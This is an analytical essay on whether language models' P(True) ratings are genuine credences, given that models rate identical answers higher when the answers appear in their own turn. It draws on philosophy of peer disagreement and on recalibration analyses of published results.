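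Most of these experiments measure liking, and whether "wonderful" goes with "GPT" has no true answer. The chatbot ratings come closest to a factual judgment, since a medical chatbot can be more or less safe. But the scenarios gave no facts that would make one of the two chatbots safer, and the model was rating a product rather than an answer it had given. The experiments show that a model's evaluations can depend on who it is told it is, but they provide no estimate of how much P(True) would change.

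### Can the turn matter when the label doesn't?

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models' ratings of code correctness depended on which turn the code appeared in, but not on whether the models were merely told they had written it. This looks like the opposite of the label result, where every judge responded to such a statement even though nothing else changed.

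One possible reason is that the two experiments asked different kinds of question. Code either works or doesn't, and a model can look for a reason why it wouldn't. No similar fact determines whether a set of story constraints deserves a 4 or a 5, so a hint about authorship can more easily influence the score. The results for research proposals partly support this explanation, since the label affected ratings of novelty and excitement more than ratings of effectiveness. They don't show that labels never affect factual judgments.

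The choice of baseline could also matter. Most of the label effect in the story-constraint experiment came from lower scores for work labeled "another language model". Adding "your own" to unlabeled work raised the average by only 0.15 points out of seven. Comparing a statement of the model's authorship with no statement would therefore probably show a small effect, even if the model responded to labels in the same way.

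The third possibility is that a label is better at removing ownership than at creating it. Text in the assistant turn counts as the model's own by default. When a user pastes text and says the model wrote it, the text still appears in the user turn, and the only evidence of authorship is the user's claim. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, the label went against the default and removed Gemma's resistance to changing a visible answer. The question had a correct answer, so labels can affect factual choices, at least when they remove ownership.

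The results can therefore be reconciled, but the explanation was put together after the fact and each part needs testing. The experiments also used different models. The label studies can't test this explanation because they didn't place the rated work in the assistant turn.

A direct test would vary position and attribution independently, using answers already known to be right or wrong. Each answer would appear in the assistant turn and in the user turn, with three attributions in each: to the model, to another model or to nobody. The researcher would ask for P(True) in all six versions. The rating will stay the same across attributions if only position matters, and across turns if only attribution matters. If attribution can stop a model treating an answer as its own but does little to make it do so, attributing an assistant-turn answer to another model will lower its rating to about the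 user-turn level, while attributing a user-turn answer to the model will raise its rating very little.

Position would still explain only part of the effect. Models also favored their own replies when both replies appeared in the user turn without labels, and rewriting the replies reduced that preference. Tsui found a direction in two models' activations that distinguishes the assistant turn from the user turn. If subtracting it lowered P(True) for an answer in the assistant turn but did not change the preference for the model's own unlabeled replies, the two effects would probably have different causes.

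## Can a truth judgment that depends on authorship be a credence?

Whether James Monroe was the third US president doesn't depend on who gave that answer. As Kadavath and colleagues note, the validity of an answer is an external fact even when the model supplied the answer. But P(True) often rises when an identical answer moves into the model's own turn. This suggests an argument against treating it as a degree of belief:

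1. A credence in a proposition should depend only on the proposition and the evidence for it.
2. Changing the apparent author of an answer changes neither of these.
3. P(True) changes with the apparent author.

So P(True) isn't purely a credence in the proposition.

The experiments support step 3, at least for many models and tasks. Step 2 is more doubtful, because the fact that a model gave an answer might be evidence that the answer is right. Step 1 is a rule about how credences should behave, and real credences often break it. A gambler who becomes more confident that a horse will win just after betting on it still has a credence, though a badly formed one. So even if step 2 is true, the argument doesn't settle whether P(True) is an irrational credence or something else.

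### When having said it is evidence

Suppose a model rates "Monroe" at 0.40 when a user supplies the answer and 0.56 when the answer appears in its own turn, a rise close to the average on four-option MMLU. Bayes' rule says how strong the evidence from authorship must be to justify that. The odds of the answer being right go from 0.40/0.60 to 0.56/0.44, so they have to be multiplied by

$$\frac{0.56/0.44}{0.40/0.60} \approx 1.9.$$

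This factor is the likelihood ratio. The rise is reasonable if the model is 1.9 times as likely to give this answer when the answer is right as when it is wrong.

Most models would easily meet that standard. Suppose a model gets 70% of four-option questions right and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other options. It chooses an option 70% of the time when that option is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 7, which raises a probability of 0.40 to 0.82. With mistakes spread the same way, even a model that got only 39% of the questions right would have a ratio of 1.9. If the 70% model made all its mistakes by choosing one tempting option, the ratio for that option would fall to 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3, which would still raise 0.40 to 0.61.

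So "I said it" could justify more than the observed rise, and step 2 is false for anyone who knows only how accurate the model is. This could also help explain why Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found totals well over 100% when each of four exclusive options appeared as the model's own answer. For example, a model might rate the four options 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 in the user turn. If it multiplies an option's odds by 1.9 when the option appears in its own turn, the ratings become 0.56, 0.45, 0.32 and 0.17, which total about 1.5. The model has reasoned correctly in each conversation, but in at least three of them the researchers gave it false evidence about which answer it gave. This can't be the whole explanation, because the totals were also above 100% in the user turn.

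### Counting the same evidence twice

The likelihood ratio of 7 is right for an outsider. Someone who knows nothing about American history and gives each of the four options a 25% chance should raise the model's answer to 70% after hearing it. But the model's 0.40 comes from the same parameters that produced the answer, so whatever made it say "Monroe" has already raised that rating.

Let $H$ be the proposition that the answer is right, $K$ everything the model's parameters contain about the question, and $S$ the fact that the model gave the answer. Then

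$$\frac{P(H \mid S, K)}{P(\neg H \mid S, K)} = \frac{P(H \mid K)}{P(\neg H \mid K)} \times \frac{P(S \mid H, K)}{P(S \mid \neg H, K)}.$$

If $K$ and the random draw of tokens fully determine the model's answer, then given $K$, the model is just as likely to output "Monroe" whether or not Monroe is right. The last ratio is therefore 1, and the rating should stay at 0.40.

A model that ignored this would become overconfident. Suppose its knowledge justifies a credence of 0.70 in "Jefferson" and 0.10 in each of the other options, and it answers "Jefferson". If it then treats its answer as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7, its credence rises to 0.94, although only 70% of such answers are right. It would overrate its answers by 24 points because it counted the same knowledge twice.

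Some evidence suggests that the rise can be too large even for an outsider. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B was right 40.5% of the time on the four-option version of SimpleQA. If its mistakes were spread evenly across the three wrong options, its answers would carry a likelihood ratio of 0.405/0.198, or about 2.0. In their fitted model, seeing its first answer raised the log-odds of Gemma's confidence by 1.35, which multiplies the odds by about 3.9. So Gemma gave its answer nearly twice the weight it would deserve as completely new evidence. However, Gemma may not have known how inaccurate it was on these questions, and the experiment measured the probability of giving the same final answer, not a judgment of truth.

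### When earlier reasoning is lost

The double-counting reply assumes that the model can still use all its original evidence when it rates the answer, which isn't always true. Suppose a reasoning model adds up 40 figures from a table over several hundred tokens, and gets such totals right 90% of the time. The developer's system then discards the working and keeps only the total. If the model is asked for an immediate verdict, it can't redo the addition. The total by itself looks no more than possible, so the model would give it a credence of 0.40 if a user supplied it. But if the model knows that it produced the total by careful addition, its credence should be about 0.90, because the total now carries information that is no longer available in any other form.

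Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006) gives a rule for using the opinion of an advisor whose information differs from yours. In his example, a trusted weather forecaster thinks rain is unlikely but doesn't know that you have been seeding the clouds. Under the rule, you should adopt the probability the forecaster would have if told about the seeding. Elga applies the same rule to your future self, who may have forgotten things you know now.

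By analogy, a model should rate an earlier answer by what its earlier pass would conclude if it also had the current prompt. If nothing has been added and the earlier reasoning is gone, the model should defer to the answer as far as that pass was reliable. If the user has since pasted in a document that settles the question, the earlier answer should count for little.

The reply also fails if a truth query doesn't draw on everything the model knows. On three sets of questions, GPT-OSS-120B's P(True) was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, while the probability of the answers' tokens did separate them. Since the rating didn't reflect something that had influenced the answer, the answer could count as extra evidence.

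Some theories of human confidence make a similar assumption. In these "second-order" accounts, as Kumaran and colleagues describe them, people use their own choices as a proxy for the evidence behind those choices when they estimate whether they were right. That makes sense if the part of the mind that estimates confidence has only partial access to that evidence.

Researchers could measure how much of the rise is justified by collecting many answers that a model rates at 0.40 in the user turn and dividing them into those the model would produce itself and those it wouldn't. If 40% of each group is right, authorship adds no information and the rating should stay at 0.40. If 56% of the model's own answers are right, the evidence justifies a rise to 0.56. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report this comparison. In their main experiment, an option's appearance in the assistant turn carried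 no information about whether it was right, since all four options appeared there. Any weight the models gave to authorship was therefore a mistake, even if the same weight would have been sensible in ordinary use.

### Does one's own opinion deserve extra weight?

Philosophers have discussed a closely related question about people. Suppose you and a friend disagree about which horse won a race, and beforehand you thought that if you disagreed, each of you would be equally likely to be wrong. Elga calls such a friend an epistemic peer. On what Elga calls the extra weight view, you may favor your own judgment because it is yours. He defends the equal weight view, on which you should think each of you is equally likely to be right.

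His main argument is that giving their own opinions extra weight would let people conclude, from disagreements alone, that they are the better judge. If you are 70% confident that you are right each time you and your friend disagree, then after 100 disagreements you should expect to have been right about 70 times and your friend about 30, without checking a single result. You would then have strong evidence that you are the better judge, which is absurd. The same objection applies to a language model that gives its own answers a bonus over those of an equally accurate model. After many questions, it could conclude that it was the better model, when it had learned only that the two disagreed.

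Authorship can still matter. On Elga's refined version of the view, your confidence that you are right should match how likely you thought it was, before considering the question, that you would be right in such circumstances. If you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and it is hot, you may favor your own answer. You may also favor it if you calculate your share of a modest dinner bill as $28 and your friend says $280, because you would have expected to be right when the other answer seemed absurd. A model that gets 80% of table questions right may likewise give its own answer more weight than the answer of a model that gets 50% right.

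This suggests a better version of step 2, in which the author of an answer may affect its rating, but only through how reliable that author is on questions of this kind. The rule has to work in both directions, so a weak model should become more confident when told that an answer came from a stronger one. This is a more demanding test than whether the rating changes. Gemma probably fails it, since it stuck to its own visible answer but not to one credited to another model of similar size.

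Roger White's *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009) asks whether we should treat our own beliefs as we might treat someone else's, as readings from a more or less reliable instrument. If we should, it seems that we can't trust our own convictions over another person's without some prior reason to think ourselves more accurate. White uses probability to suggest that this problem may not be as bad as it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* lists four approaches to doubts about one's own judgment, including the related one of matching confidence to expected reliability, as one would with a measuring instrument.

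In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly objects that the equal weight view lets opinions override the evidence they were based on. Suppose two people with the same evidence have credences of 0.8 and 0.2, and the evidence actually supports 0.2. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5, and the same would be true if the evidence supported 0.8.

Kelly's one-person version is closer to the case of a model reading its own answer. A person studies some evidence and arrives at a credence of 0.7 in a claim. They now have one more piece of evidence, the fact that their credence is 0.7. If that fact swamped the original evidence, 0.7 would automatically be the right credence. If they had misread the evidence and arrived at 0.8, then 0.8 would be right instead, and the same would go for any other credence they arrived at.

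Kelly favors the Total Evidence View, on which people's opinions count alongside the original evidence and don't replace it. Kelly allows that opinions may be all there is to go on if people have forgotten the original evidence, which matches the exception for a model's discarded reasoning. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, also rejects the principle that a judgment makes the evidence behind it irrelevant, and argues that many popular theories depend on that principle. *Respecting All The Evidence* argues that both ordinary evidence and evidence about what that evidence supports should affect what we believe.

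Kelly gives another example. Two people look at evidence that supports a credence of 0.3, misjudge it in the same direction, and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. When they average their credences, both settle on 0.8, and each seems to have confirmed the other's error. A model's answer and its later rating of that answer are even more likely to share an error, because the same training shaped both. Elga acknowledges that, with several peers, the equal weight view has to allow for how independently they reached their conclusions. Two passes through the same network are far from independent, so their agreement should count for little.

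### What would make the number a credence?

These arguments about what a model's credence should be assume that it has one. Keeling and Street think it is at least plausible that language models have credences, but they find the current evidence inconclusive. The authorship gap illustrates why they distrust the usual ways of measuring credence. Two reasonable ways of asking about the same proposition give 0.40 and 0.56, and nothing in the method shows which number, if either, is the model's degree of belief.

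*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for deciding whether a representation inside a model is like a belief: it should be accurate, be coherent, work uniformly across subjects and guide what the model does. These criteria also help in assessing P(True). The authorship gap and totals above 100% both count against its coherence.

Better evidence that a model's confidence guides its behavior comes from answer probabilities, not from P(True). Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's confidence in its first answer predicted whether it would change its mind. When that answer was hidden and an adviser with a stated accuracy of 50% disagreed, Gemma switched more than half the time if its confidence was below about 0.77. The threshold rose to 0.92 for an adviser with 60% accuracy and 0.96 for one with 70%. A credence should guide behavior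 in this orderly way, but the thresholds are much too high. The questions had two options, so an adviser who is right half the time does no better than chance and shouldn't change anyone's mind.

There are at least three ways to interpret a P(True) that depends on authorship.

The most familiar view is that the model has one real credence and authorship biases its report of it, like a scale that reads two kilos too heavy. Most researchers write about the problem this way, and the view fits the fact that some models' ratings separate right answers from wrong ones even in the assistant turn. If it is correct, the bias should be regular enough for researchers to estimate and subtract. The evidence for that is poor. The rise in Qwen3 30B's ratings on MMLU was several times larger on the verbal scale than with P(True), so a correction for one method would not work for the other.

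Another possibility is that the model has no single credence in the answer, and each prompt produces its own. Then 0.40 and 0.56 would both be genuine credences. This is plausible because all of a network's probabilities depend on the preceding text. People also seem to have beliefs that come and go with the situation, such as a name they can remember at home but not in an exam. But if this is right, we can't say how confident the model is that Monroe was the third president without specifying a prompt. The idea also risks becoming untestable, because if the ratings within one kind of prompt don't add up to 100%, a defender can always say that each option created its own context.

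Finally, the number may express the model's commitment to what it has said. People who assert something are expected to stand by it when asked "Are you sure?", and a model trained on human conversations could easily learn that pattern. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offer a similar explanation when they interpret the effect as a form of self-consistency. Commitment would explain why ratings rose most for wrong answers that the models rated near zero in the user turn. But if the number expressed only commitment, it would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all, and the models' ratings sometimes do. The models in the advice experiment also gave up their answers far too readily when someone disagreed, which is odd if they were committed to those answers.

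These interpretations predict different behavior when something depends on the answer. A researcher could let the model either pass or submit the answer, gaining a point if it is right and losing one if it is wrong. At a credence of 0.40 it should pass, and at 0.56 it should submit. If it rates the answer at 0.56 in its own turn but passes in both turns, the extra 0.16 looks like commitment or a biased report. If it passes in the user turn and submits in its own, the change also affects its decisions, which suggests either two context-bound credences or a bias in the belief itself. The test would need a version in which another speaker makes the final choice, because the model may also submit its own answer to stand by it.

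### People favor their own arguments too

Human beliefs would fail a strict test of independence from authorship. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) had people solve reasoning problems and write arguments for their answers. The participants then evaluated arguments presented as other people's, one of which was actually their own. Among those who didn't notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it when their answer was invalid than when it was valid, so presenting the argument as a stranger's made them better at spotting bad reasoning.

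This is the closest human counterpart to moving an answer into the user's turn. The natural conclusion is that the participants still had beliefs about the reasoning problems but held other people's arguments to a higher standard than their own.

Making a choice can also change what people report perceiving. In a study by Jazayeri and Movshon that Kumaran and colleagues discuss, participants first made a two-way choice about the direction a field of dots was moving, then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates were heavily biased toward their choice. One explanation is that people commit to a choice and stop tracking the other possibilities, which saves mental effort and keeps their judgments consistent.

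The comparison shows that dependence on authorship doesn't by itself rule out credence, but not that language models have credences. We attribute beliefs to people based on much more than their answers to one kind of question. A person who thinks a bridge is unsafe says so, avoids it and warns others, and keeps doing so for weeks. A chat model usually starts each conversation with no record of the last, so there is less independent behavior to weigh against an inconsistent rating, and the inconsistency matters more than it would for a person.

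### What recalibration can repair

A developer may only want a number that predicts how often the model is right, whatever that number measures. Recalibration uses a sample of marked answers to replace each rating with the share of answers at that rating that were correct. Whether this works depends on how authorship affects individual ratings.

Suppose a model gives 200 answers. Half have a 60% chance of being right and half have a 20% chance, and the model rates them 0.60 and 0.20 when they appear in the user turn. When they appear in its own turn, its ratings rise by 0.20 on average. The table compares a rise of 0.20 for every answer with a rise for only the weaker answers.

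| | User turn | Own turn, same rise for all | Own turn, rise varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of answers with a 60% chance | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Rating of answers with a 20% chance | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ratings after recalibration | 0.60 and 0.20 | 0.60 and 0.20 | 0.40 for all |
| ECE after recalibration | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score after recalibration | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
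| AUROC after recalibration | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The two kinds of rise produce the same average and the same calibration error. Recalibration fully corrects the constant rise. The varying rise leaves strong and weak answers with the same rating, and no adjustment based on the rating alone can separate them again. The recalibrated rating is right on average and has an ECE of zero, but it can no longer be used to tell which answers to trust.

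Recalibration can correct a rise in ratings even if some answers rise by more points than others. Ratings can't all rise by 0.20, for example, because an answer rated 0.95 would exceed 1. If authorship multiplied every answer's odds by 1.9, a rating of 0.40 would become 0.56 and a rating of 0.90 would become about 0.94. Recalibration could undo this, because equal ratings would stay equal and the order would stay the same. The change is permanent only if answers that deserve different ratings end up with the same rating or swap order.

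The same limit applies to the temperature adjustment that Kadavath and colleagues used on a chat model. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that this adjustment couldn't fix.

The experiments with turns suggest that much of the rise does vary. The table shows how many percentage points higher each model's average P(True) was in the assistant turn than in the user turn, according to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues.

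| Model | MMLU, four options | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 17.0 | 10.9 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 36.6 | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 36.3 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0 | 8.5 | 9.3 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.2 | 16.2 | 1.8 | 20.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.8 | 2.2 | 19.9 | 6.3 |

If a developer measured Llama 3.1 70B's rise on four-option MMLU and subtracted those 11 points everywhere, about 26 points of the rise would remain on GSM8K, and the correction would be about 7 points too large on MMLU without options. For Gemma 3 27B, the MMLU correction would be about 14 points too large on GSM8K. These are gaps between two prompts and may not be entirely inflation, but they show that a correction learned on one kind of question can't be assumed to work on another.

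Measuring the rise separately for each kind of question would help, but not with differences between answers to the same kind of question, which seem large in the scatter plot of MMLU ratings. Collecting both ratings for every answer and fitting a correction to the pair would handle those differences better, because the two ratings together contain information that neither has alone. This requires a second query per answer.

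### Is the user-turn number any closer to the truth about the model?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend asking about the answer in a user message because this puts the model in the role of a more objective observer. This improves calibration on average, which makes the model's stated confidence more useful but not more sincere. If someone habitually exaggerates their confidence, subtracting 20 points from every figure they give may improve their forecasts, but the lower figures still aren't what they believe.

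Dorst's *Being Rational and Being Wrong* argues that calibration scores are a great guide to how wrong someone's past judgments were, and so to how to do better, but a poor guide to how rational those judgments were. A model could weigh its evidence well and still be badly calibrated on questions chosen to mislead it.

Calibration isn't always better in the user turn. Qwen3 4B's average P(True) on four-option MMLU was 16.4 points higher in the assistant turn, but the ECE differed by only 0.2 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Anyone who called the lower ratings the model's real credence would need a reason other than calibration.

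The user turn isn't neutral either, because a request to check an answer often implies that something is wrong with it. We could just as reasonably treat plain text as the undistorted format. Its calibration errors were closer to those in the assistant turn, so that choice would favor the higher numbers.

Agreement between the turns is also not enough to show that a judgment is a credence. On MMLU without options, Qwen3 30B's P(True) differed by only 0.6 points between them, so by this measure the model passes the authorship test. On the same questions, its stated percentage was 25.6 points higher in its own turn and its verbal rating 28.3 points higher. P(True) may be the better measure of this model's credence because it changes less, or it may just respond less to everything. To find out, researchers would have to test whether P(True) changes when it should, for example when the prompt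 includes a document that supports or contradicts the answer.
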